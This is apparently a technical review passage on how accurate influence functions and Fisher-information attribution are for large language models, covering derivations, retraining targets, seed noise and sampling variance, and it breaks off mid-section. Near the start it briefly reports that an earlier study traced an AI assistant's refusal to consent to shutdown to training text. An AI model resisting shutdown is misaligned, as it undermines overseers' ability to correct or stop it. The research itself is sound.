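# Reliability of curvature-based attribution and influence estimates for large language models

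## Influence scores, Fisher information and two kinds of error

A large language model is a neural network with billions of numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the network predicts a large body of text well. Influence functions estimate which training documents made the finished model produce a given output. Fisher-based attribution estimates which words of the prompt, or which features inside the network, the output depends on most. Both methods need a matrix that describes curvature, i.e. how quickly the slope of the loss, or the model's predictions, change as one moves away from the model's current state. Nobody can compute that matrix exactly for a large model, so researchers estimate it from sampled outputs, simplify it and cut it down. Each of these steps can introduce an error into the influence and attribution scores.

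Influence functions are older than deep learning. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the first derivative of a statistical estimator to study how robust it is to small changes in the data. Cook, Weisberg and other statisticians developed related diagnostics for linear models, with data sets as small as 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to deep learning, mostly on image classifiers. By 2022, the largest network anyone had applied it to was a vision model with 300 million parameters. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, then applied the technique to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Among other outputs, they traced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down.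 For the largest model, the top-scoring training passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

### Next-token prediction, gradients and the Hessian

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

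pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If the first token comes next, the loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. If the third comes next, the loss is −log 0.01, or about 4.61. The loss on a whole passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

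The gradient of the loss is the list of its first derivatives, one for each parameter, and training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Derivatives with respect to the logits are easier to compute by hand. In the example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the third logit is 0.01 when the first token is correct and −0.99 when the third is. A surprising token therefore produces a much larger gradient than an expected one.

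The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move, and hence whether the loss rises steeply or hardly at all in a given direction. But a model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far more than any computer can store, let alone invert.

### Deriving the influence score

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

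J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient of this sum is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where H is the Hessian of J at θ*. This is the rate at which the parameters move as the example gains weight. What one usually wants is the effect on some output or behaviour, the query, written as a differentiable function f of the parameters. The chain rule supplies the last step:

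influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The score is a query gradient times an inverse Hessian times a training gradient, with a sign that depends on convention. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so multiplying the influence by −1/N predicts the change in f without retraining. The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, a condition that large networks do not satisfy.

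Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a completion given a prompt as their query, so a positive score means that a training sequence made the completion more likely. Koh and Liang's original score has the opposite sign because it measures how much extra weight on an example raises the loss at a test point. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also uses the loss on the query, but measures how it changes when the example is removed. Using loss instead of log-probability and removal instead of added weight each reverse the sign, so the score has the same sign as in the log-probability version. The paper also drops the factor 1/N because it is the same for every training example.

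The mean is the simplest case for checking the formula by hand. The mean of a set of numbers zᵢ is the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − zᵢ)², and the Hessian of that loss is 1. For nine zeros and a single ten, the mean is 1. The gradient of the loss on the ten is 1 − 10 = −9, so the ten's influence on the mean is 9, and the predicted effect of removing it is −9/10. The true effect is −1, since the remaining numbers are all zero. The prediction falls short by a tenth because the formula extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change.

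The inverse Hessian has no effect when the Hessian is 1, but in a real model it divides the part of the gradient along each principal direction of the Hessian by the curvature in that direction. Koh and Liang describe the inverse as the "resistance" of the other training points. A single example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is flat, but not where it curves sharply, because many other examples hold the parameters in place there. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared to help the prediction, merely because pixel values are never negative. With the inverse included, many images with the same label turned out to be harmful.

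### How the Fisher matrix measures a change in predictions

The Hessian depends on which tokens happen to follow in the training text. The Fisher information matrix replaces those tokens with the model's own outputs:

F(θ) = E[∇log p(y | x, θ) ∇log p(y | x, θ)ᵀ]

Here x is a context from the data, y is an output drawn from the model's distribution for that context, and the average is over both. Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entries are products of pairs of derivatives. Using the labels in the data for y instead gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn against treating it as an estimate of the true Fisher.

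The Fisher matrix has a concrete meaning in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Let the parameters move by a small step d, and expand log p(y | θ + d) around θ. The constant terms cancel. The first-order term contains the average of ∇log p(y) under the model's own probabilities. Since p(y) ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y), and probabilities always sum to one, that average is zero. What remains is the second-order term, −½ dᵀ E[∇² log p] d. By the same reasoning, the second derivatives of the probabilities also sum to zero, and this makes −E[∇² log p] equal to the average outer product of gradients, as Kunstner and colleagues point out. Hence, for small d,

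KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₊d) ≈ ½ dᵀ F d

KL divergence is not symmetric in general, but *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) notes that its second-order term is the same in both directions. The Fisher matrix therefore behaves locally like a squared distance between predictions.

### A three-token example

Return to the model that gives three tokens probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and let the direction of interest raise the third logit while leaving the other two alone. If the model outputs the third token, the derivative of its log-probability along this direction is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. If it outputs either of the others, the derivative is −0.01. The Fisher value is the average of the squared derivative, with the model's probabilities as weights:

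0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.009801 + 0.000099 = 0.0099

The Fisher information for a single logit is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the corresponding output. When p is 0.01, this equals 0.01 × 0.99, and 99 per cent of the value comes from an output that the model produces once in a hundred times.

Under the KL formula, raising the third logit by 0.1 should produce a divergence of ½ × 0.1² × 0.0099, or 0.0000495. The exact divergence is 0.0000512, about 3 per cent more. For a step of 1, the formula gives 0.00495 but the exact value is 0.00704, so the approximation is already poor when the third token's odds rise by a factor of 2.7.

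The Fisher matrix for all three logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and ppᵀ contains the product of every pair of probabilities. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for scoring the tokens of a prompt, starts from the same expression. In the example, the diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix are 0.0900, 0.0819 and 0.0099, so the same change to a logit affects the predictions about nine times as much for the first logit as for the third.

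### Derivatives in parameters and derivatives in activations

Logits are only the last step of the computation. To find how sensitive the predictions are to some earlier quantity, one needs the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to that quantity. With J now standing for the Jacobian, the Fisher matrix becomes

F = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J

The quantity can be the model's parameters, or it can be an input or internal activation. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the uses are quite different. Because the literature calls both matrices "the Fisher", a reader can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

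For training-data influence, the derivatives in the expression above are taken with respect to the parameters, and the expression is averaged over many contexts. The resulting Fisher matrix replaces the Hessian. This is well justified for softmax with cross-entropy, where the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ whichever token is correct, and so is the same whether the labels come from the data or from the model. The Fisher matrix therefore equals the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian obtained by treating the network as locally linear in its parameters. The omitted part of the Hessian depends on the network's own curvature multiplied by its prediction errors, and it shrinks as the model fits the data. The Fisher matrix also never has negative curvature, whereas the Hessian can. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) accordingly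 write the influence score with F⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. Grosse and colleagues make the same replacement, add a positive constant to the diagonal before inverting (damping), and compute the inverse with a structured approximation called EK-FAC.

Sensitivity analysis holds the parameters fixed and differentiates with respect to the prompt or the activations in a single context. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) differentiates with respect to a classifier's input, so that ½ δᵀFδ approximates the divergence caused by a small perturbation δ. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for activations, in which a push of size α along a direction v changes the model's predictions by about ½α² vᵀFv. Liu and colleagues explain that the second-order term is the lowest-order term that can distinguish between tokens in the prompt, because the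 divergence has its minimum, zero, at the unperturbed input and its gradient there is zero for every token.

The local formula matches measurements well. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, perturbed activations at three depths in 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and compared the resulting KL divergence with the value predicted from the Fisher matrix. Over 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. This is good evidence for the formula for small steps in activation space, but it does not show whether an inverse Fisher matrix in parameter space predicts the effect of removing a document.

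Inverting the Fisher matrix also changes how an approximation error affects the score. If an approximation makes the Fisher value in some direction ten times too small, a sensitivity score along that direction will also be ten times too small, but the direction's contribution to an influence score, before damping, will be ten times too large. Influence calculations magnify flat directions, which a sensitivity analysis can often ignore.

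### Bias, variance and the order of the scores

The error in an estimate has two components, bias and variance. If the estimation were repeated many times with fresh random draws, the results would scatter around an average. The bias is the distance between that average and the true value, and the variance is the mean squared distance of the results from that average. The expected squared error of a single estimate is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the variance to a tenth but does not change the bias. Using more computation to average more estimates therefore reduces only the variance, and a result that is the same on every run may still be wrong.

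Koh and Liang's experiments show both variance and bias. To avoid inverting the Hessian, they approximated the product of its inverse and the query gradient with a random procedure that uses one training example at a time. They averaged ten repeats of 5,000 steps each, and the scores closely matched the effect of removing examples and retraining. Scores from a single repeat had more variance but still identified the most influential examples. The bias appeared with a different classifier, a support vector machine, whose loss consists of two straight segments. The second derivative of this loss is zero except at the corner, so the formula included almost no curvature and considerably overestimated the effect of removing an example. More repeats would not have reduced this error, because it was not random. When they computed the scores from a smoothed version of the loss, the correlation with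 retraining rose to 0.95.

A ranking can be correct even when the scores are wrong, because it depends only on how the scores compare. In the example of the mean, the formula understates the effect of removing each number by a tenth, so it ranks all ten correctly but gets every non-zero effect wrong. Any error that multiplies all scores by the same positive factor, or adds the same constant to them, leaves the order unchanged. Random errors rarely change the order if they are small compared with the gaps between scores. If two examples have true scores of 10 and 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 will almost never swap them, but if the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, it will swap them nearly half the time.

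Rankings lose this protection when the error differs from one example to the next. Barshan and colleagues deliberately introduced a factor that varies by example, and it changed the rankings substantially. Ordinary influence scores favour outliers and mislabelled examples, whose large gradients affect nearly every prediction, so they divided each score by a measure of the example's effect on the whole model. On an image classifier, they collected the five top-ranked training examples for each of 10,000 test images. The ordinary scores returned only 4,869 distinct examples, while the rescaled scores returned about 26,430. An approximation that distorts gradient lengths unevenly could unintentionally change a ranking just as much.

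Choosing a short list of documents to read requires only that the top of the ranking be accurate, but claiming that deleting those documents would remove a behaviour requires accurate magnitudes. Influence estimates have a weaker record on magnitudes. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work on deleting groups of examples as showing high rank correlation but possibly large absolute errors.

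Sindlinger and colleagues tested how much influence rankings change with the approximation used, in a language model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. They scored 500,000 candidate sentences for each grammatical phenomenon. Rankings from K-FAC and EK-FAC, which corrects K-FAC's estimate of the curvature in each direction, had a correlation of at least 0.97. Rankings made with a different scheme for compressing the gradients had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the others. These figures are rough because the study used only 16 query pairs per phenomenon. Agreement between two approximations is also weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with retraining, since K-FAC and EK-FAC share most of their assumptions and could be wrong in the same way.

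## What change in training an influence score predicts

Researchers usually judge influence scores by retraining the model without a given example, but there are several ways to retrain. Training can start again from random parameters or continue from the finished ones, and it can repeat the original run step by step or make new random choices. These procedures give different results, so an estimate's bias depends on which result it is meant to predict, and the same score can be nearly exact for one and useless for another.

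### Leave-one-out, group and distributional targets

Let A(D, s) stand for the parameters that training on a data set D produces with random seed s. The seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The leave-one-out effect of an example z on a query f is

f(A(D without z, s′)) − f(A(D, s))

If s′ equals s, this is how the model from one actual training run would have differed without z, with all the randomness unchanged. If both seeds vary freely, the outcome is random, so the sensible target is a change in the distribution of trained models. This is usually the change in the average of f over many seeds, but it can also be the change in the spread of f. Group removal deletes a set of examples at once.

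A toy model makes these effects easy to compute. It has two parameters, a and b, and is trained on 1,000 numbers by minimising squared error. It predicts a for 10 examples of a rare kind and b for the other 990, so training sets each parameter to the mean of its group. The query is a + b. Example A is in the rare group and lies 1 above that group's mean, while example B is in the common group and lies 20 above its mean. Deleting A and retraining lowers the query by 1/9, or 0.111. Deleting B and retraining lowers it by only 20/989, or 0.020, because b is averaged over the 989 examples that remain. The leave-one-out effect of A is therefore more than five times that of B.

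The effect of deleting a group of examples can differ from the sum of their influence scores. Suppose that five of the rare examples lie 1 above the mean and the other five lie 1 below it. The influence formula predicts that deleting one of the upper five lowers a by 0.1. It adds up the scores in a group, so it predicts a fall of 0.5 for deleting all five. The true fall is 1, because only the lower five remain.

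### Why the classical derivation fails for language models

The derivation of the influence score requires a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, but the loss does not have to be convex, i.e. curve upwards everywhere. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) call the belief that it must be convex a common misconception. They explain that the formula correctly predicts how any strict local minimum shifts. But large networks do not usually end training at a strict local minimum.

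Large language models have more parameters than the training data can determine, so different parameter values can fit the data equally well. Suppose a model's output on every training input is u + v, and the target is 1. Every pair of parameters that adds up to 1 fits perfectly, so the loss is flat along a line and the Hessian has no inverse. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), but from (1, 0) it doesn't move. If the output on a new input is u, the two resulting models predict 0.5 and 1, even though both fit the training data perfectly.

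The curvature can also be negative in some directions. Its inverse is then negative too, so the formula moves the parameters the wrong way in those directions, and giving an example more weight appears to raise its own loss. Finally, developers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero. If they then delete an example and train further, most of the change may come from the extra training. Grosse and colleagues therefore used the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as the target for their language models instead of leave-one-out retraining, because the PBRF is well defined at parameters that are not a minimum.

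### From leave-one-out retraining to the PBRF

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) introduced the PBRF in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They divide the discrepancy between leave-one-out retraining and a computed influence score into five parts. They call three of the parts "gaps", because those reflect a change of target, and the other two "errors".

The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting point and continuing training from the finished parameters θˢ. Both reach the same parameters when there is a single minimum, but they may not in the example with u and v.

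The next gap, the proximity gap, comes from damping. Damping adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which has the same effect as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the training loss. The penalty keeps the model closer to θˢ than it would otherwise be. Bae and colleagues compare this to continuing training for only a limited number of steps.

The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early. To remove the effect of further training, they replace the loss on the data with a penalty for changing the model's predictions. The finished parameters are then optimal by construction, and only the deletion of z can move them. With all three changes in place, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

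(1/N) Σᵢ D(θ, θˢ; xᵢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss at the new outputs minus its linear approximation around the old outputs. For softmax with cross-entropy, the correct token enters the loss only through a linear term, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. The PBRF therefore describes a model that does worse on z while its other predictions and its parameters stay as close as possible to what they were.

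The linearisation error comes from replacing this objective with a local approximation. For a small step d, the average KL divergence is about ½ dᵀFd, and the loss on z changes by about ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀd. Setting the derivative of the approximate objective to zero gives

d = (1/N) (F + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

where I is the identity matrix. This is the damped influence formula with the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, and the derivation nowhere assumes that training reached a minimum. The solver error is whatever inaccuracy remains because one can only approximate the product with the inverse matrix.

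Bae and colleagues measured all five parts on tasks that included regression, image classification and language modelling. The three gaps were larger than the two errors throughout, by a factor of at least ten for most networks. In the only language model they tested, a two-layer transformer, the non-convergence gap was the largest. They also deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. The rank correlations were as follows.

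| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence scores had almost no relation to the results of retraining from the original starting point, but they tracked the PBRF well, except on LeNet. Some of this agreement is built in, since Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF from the same modifications that make the influence formula computable. The high correlations show that the local approximation is sound, but not that the PBRF is the right quantity to estimate. A model trained on a document and then pushed to predict it badly may differ greatly from one that never saw it. Bae and colleagues argue that many uses, such as finding mislabelled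 examples, do not need exact leave-one-out effects.

The choice of target can reverse a ranking even in the toy model, which has a single minimum and no seed noise. For an example that lies r above the mean of a group of n, the PBRF lowers that group's parameter by

r / (n − 1 + λN)

With λ = 0, this is exactly the leave-one-out effect. With λ = 0.1, the effect of A is 1/109, or 0.009, and the effect of B is 20/1089, or 0.018, so B now matters twice as much as A. Damping acts like λN = 100 extra examples that hold each parameter in place, which greatly reduces effects in a group of 10 but barely changes them in a group of 990. Both rankings are correct for their own targets, but the damped one systematically gives less weight to examples whose effect depends on rarely used parameters.

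The PBRF is still used as a target. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which applies influence functions to activation steering methods, describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF.

### The dispute over fragility

The work on the PBRF was a reply to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020). Koh and Liang had reported good agreement with retraining for a network of about 2,600 parameters, and Basu and colleagues tested whether this held more widely. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between influence scores and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.508 even after damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation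 from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse. Basu and colleagues attributed much of the failure to high curvature, which makes the linear extrapolation inaccurate.

Bae and colleagues replied that such tests compared influence functions with the wrong target. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes this as asking the "wrong question". This cannot fully explain the Iris results. Basu and colleagues had trained those networks to convergence and restarted training from the final parameters, so neither the warm-start gap nor the non-convergence gap should have been large.

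Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They suspected that the original result reflected a lack of statistical testing. They also criticised the method of validation. On a network for handwritten digits, the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum. Rank correlation could also mislead, since two networks both scored 0.85 although the predicted changes followed the true ones closely in only one of them. On larger image networks, however, they found that the predicted changes correlated poorly with those from retraining, as Basu and colleagues had reported.

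### How much of the leave-one-out error is seed noise

Basu and colleagues noticed that the retraining results on ImageNet were themselves noisy. Mlodozeniec and colleagues later centred their account on this noise. Two training runs on identical data give different models, and deleting one example from a large data set usually changes the model far less than changing the seed does.

Suppose deleting an example shifts the average output by 0.01, and outputs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between one run with the example and one without it has a standard deviation of 0.14, fourteen times the effect. Averaging 100 runs on each side reduces this to 0.014, which is still larger than the effect, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 0.0045. Even a perfect prediction of the average effect would have almost no correlation with the differences measured from single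 retraining runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that predicts concrete strength. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero for single runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, so retraining noise accounted for most of the apparent failure in this setting. However, they made the predictions with unrolled differentiation, which follows an example's effect through every training step, rather than with influence functions.

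They then proved a connection between the two methods. Let r be the first-order change in the parameters from deleting z. With step size η, each training step changes r on average to

(I − ηH) r + (η/N) ∇L(z, θ)

If the parameters settle at a minimum, H and the gradient on z stop changing, and r converges to the value where the two terms balance, (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), which is the influence formula. In flat directions, where H is zero, r is not driven towards a fixed value, so it keeps whatever earlier steps left there. By the theorem, unrolled differentiation therefore converges to the influence function plus an unknown component in the flat directions. The theorem allows non-convex losses and many connected minima, but assumes that the gradient on z has no component in the flat directions and that training converges fast enough.

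When we account for the seeds, an influence function estimates how far each possible trained model would shift from the minimum it reached. Applying these shifts to a sample of trained models gives an approximate sample of the models that training without z would produce. In the concrete experiment, influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little to the predictions. The theorem does not cover a language model whose training ended well before convergence.

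Removing an example can also change how much a prediction varies across training runs, not just its average. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions far more variable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of two data sets by their effect on the average and on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8 per cent of their members for one data set and 11 per cent for the other, about the 10 per cent expected by chance. Influence functions predicted changes in the variance poorly. An influence score that correctly predicts no change in the average may therefore miss an example that makes a behaviour appear in some training runs but not in others.

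### MAGIC and the effect within one run

Someone investigating a particular model may not care what models other seeds would have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no attribution method can reduce the part of its squared error that comes from variance between seeds. They remove this part by fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the training data completely determine the model.

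MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the query with respect to the weight of every training example in that run. It starts from the query gradient at the final parameters and goes back through training one step at a time. At each step it computes how much each example in the batch contributed to the query, and then how the query depends on the parameters before the step. An example's score is the sum of its contributions. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so MAGIC stores a few and recomputes the rest.

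Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's influence scores by deleting random 1 per cent subsets of the training data and retraining. They report the linear data-modelling score (LDS), which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the retrained models. On an image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also accurately predicted the size of the changes in output. Its LDS fell when they deleted larger subsets, up to 20 per cent of the data, as one would expect from a linear extrapolation.

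MAGIC also relies on a first-order approximation, so for small deletions the linear approximation was not the main cause of the earlier failures. However, the comparison does not isolate the quality of the earlier approximations. EK-FAC estimates the PBRF, while the test measured the effect within one run, so some of EK-FAC's low score must reflect this difference in target.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one query on the image classifier, this took about 15 minutes on a single processor, much less than the alternatives, but the time grows in proportion to the number of queries. The method also needs a complete record of the training run and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which many standard procedures do not. A simple remedy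 is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse Hessian by replacing the single trained model with a cloud of models around it. They give each parameter setting θ a probability proportional to

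exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²)

so that settings with low training loss are likely, and the constant γ keeps the cloud close to the finished parameters. The target is the change in the average of f over this cloud when example z gains weight. Differentiating the average gives

Bayesian influence of z on f = −Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

Giving a training example z more weight makes parameter settings with a high loss on z less likely. If f also tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. So when f is the loss on a query, giving z more weight lowers the average query loss if the two losses are positively correlated across settings.

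If the cloud is approximately Gaussian, the leading term of this covariance is the damped influence formula, with γ as the damping constant. The next term involves the curvature of both losses, which ordinary influence functions omit. To estimate the covariance, Kreer and colleagues take gradient steps with added random noise and record the losses on the training and query examples as the parameters change. This method requires no assumption about the structure of the Hessian, but the noisy steps may sample the cloud poorly, and more samples may not remove the resulting bias.

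On an image classifier, the Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC's LDS within the margin of error and did slightly better when the data sets were small, though EK-FAC was about five times faster. The LDS of both methods varied considerably between seeds. Results for language were weaker. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method had an LDS of 0.110 even after a wide search for good settings. EK-FAC scored 0.221, and a plain product of gradients with no curvature matrix scored 0.198. The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.13, too large to rank the methods with confidence.

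The Bayesian method is faster than EK-FAC on larger models when there are few queries. It was about a hundred times faster for 18 queries and 400 training sequences on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the largest tested. EK-FAC must first fit its approximation to the curvature. Retraining a model of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison covers speed but not accuracy. In slides for a 2026 conference, Kreer and colleagues put the method's current limits at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

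They also list the choice of settings as an open problem. The constant γ, and a second constant that scales the training loss in practice, determine the size and shape of the cloud, so changing them changes what the score estimates as well as how accurate it is. For a photograph of a lemon, training images of oranges helped the classifier according to the Bayesian scores but hurt it according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges may help a model to recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another, and that the settings may determine which effect the score reflects.

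## Estimating Fisher information from sampled tokens

The Fisher matrix in the damped influence formula is an average over every token the model could produce in every context. A language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so software usually uses a single token at each position instead of averaging over all of them. The estimate is noisy but correct on average if that token is sampled from the model, whereas using the token from the training text estimates a different matrix.

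### Exact, Monte Carlo and empirical Fisher

Let g(y) stand for ∇log p(y | x, θ), the gradient of the log-probability of token y in context x. For that context, the three matrices are

exact Fisher: Σ p(y | x) g(y) g(y)ᵀ, summed over all tokens y

Monte Carlo Fisher: (1/N) Σₙ g(ŷₙ) g(ŷₙ)ᵀ, with N labels ŷₙ sampled from p(y | x)

empirical Fisher: g(y*) g(y*)ᵀ, where y* is the token that follows x in the text

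One then averages over the contexts in the data. The Monte Carlo Fisher is an unbiased estimate of the exact Fisher even when N is 1, because the expected value of a single draw is the sum in the first line. It is therefore also an unbiased estimate of the GGN, but not of the full Hessian, and its inverse is not an unbiased estimate of the inverse Fisher.

The empirical Fisher is an unbiased estimate of the average of g gᵀ over tokens drawn from the process that produced the text. Kunstner and colleagues suggest calling it the gradient's non-central second moment. The name "empirical Fisher" causes confusion because many statisticians use it for the matrix that machine-learning researchers call the Fisher, which is computed using contexts from the data but outputs from the model.

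Computing the exact matrix can take a lot of compute. The exact option for K-FAC in curvlinops, a Python library for curvature matrices, needs one backward pass for each possible output. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens therefore requires 50,000 backward passes, compared with one for a single sampled label. Multiplying the exact Fisher by a single vector v takes much less compute, because one can compute Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jv from right to left without forming the matrix. *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function* (Lev and Wilson, 2024) uses this product to estimate influence. It puts the compute required at about three evaluations of the model, compared with four for the same product with the Hessian. K-FAC and EK-FAC cannot use this shortcut directly, since they build their matrices from the gradients.

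### Sampling in the three-token example

In the earlier example, the model gives three tokens probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the exact Fisher value for the third logit is 0.0099. An estimate from one sampled token is 0.9801 (0.99²) if the model outputs the third token and 0.0001 (0.01²) otherwise. Its mean equals the exact value, but its standard deviation is about 0.098, ten times as large.

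The third token has probability 0.01, so it is absent from a sample of ten draws about 90 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰ is 0.904). The estimate is then 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller than the true value of 0.0099. If the token appears once, the estimate is 0.098, about ten times too large. No outcome of ten draws gives an estimate close to the true value. Reducing the estimate's standard deviation to 10 per cent of its mean takes about 9,700 draws.

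The same calculation works for any logit. If its token has probability p, the squared derivative is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² otherwise. These two values differ by 1 − 2p, so the variance of one draw is

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)²

| Probability of the token | Exact Fisher value | Standard deviation of one draw | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 711 |
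| 0.09 | 0.0819 | 0.235 | 821 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.098 | 9,701 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | about 1,000,000 |

The absolute error falls as the token becomes rarer, but the relative error rises. The relative error matters more for influence scores because their formula divides by the curvature.

If the token in the data is always the first one, the empirical Fisher is 0.0001 however much text one uses. It has no variance, but it is 99 times too small. It can still have a smaller expected squared error than the Monte Carlo estimate. Its squared bias is 0.0098², or 0.000096, while the variance of one Monte Carlo draw is 0.0095, so the Monte Carlo estimate has the lower squared error only with more than 99 draws. An unbiased estimate can therefore be inaccurate when N is 1, although only the Monte Carlo estimate improves with more draws.

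### Variance across labels and contexts

Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, derived the variance for neural networks in general. For one context and one parameter θᵢ, the variance of the Monte Carlo estimate from N labels is

V₁ = (1/N) Σ ∂ᵢhₐ ∂ᵢh_b ∂ᵢh_c ∂ᵢh_d (K_abcd − I_ab I_cd)

Here ∂ᵢhₐ is the derivative of logit a with respect to the parameter, I is the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the sum runs over all combinations of four logits. K is the fourth-order counterpart of I, and its entry K_abcd is the average product of the deviations for tokens a, b, c and d. Each token's deviation is its label, which is 1 if the token was sampled and 0 otherwise, minus the model's probability for that token. For a parameter that moves a single logit one for one, the formula reduces to the variance in the three-token example. Doubling every derivative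 multiplies the variance by 16 and the Fisher value by 4, so the relative error does not depend on the overall size of the gradients.

Soen and Sun also studied a second estimator, which averages −∇²log p over sampled labels. Its variance is

V₂ = (1/N) Σ ∂ᵢ²hₐ ∂ᵢ²h_b I_ab

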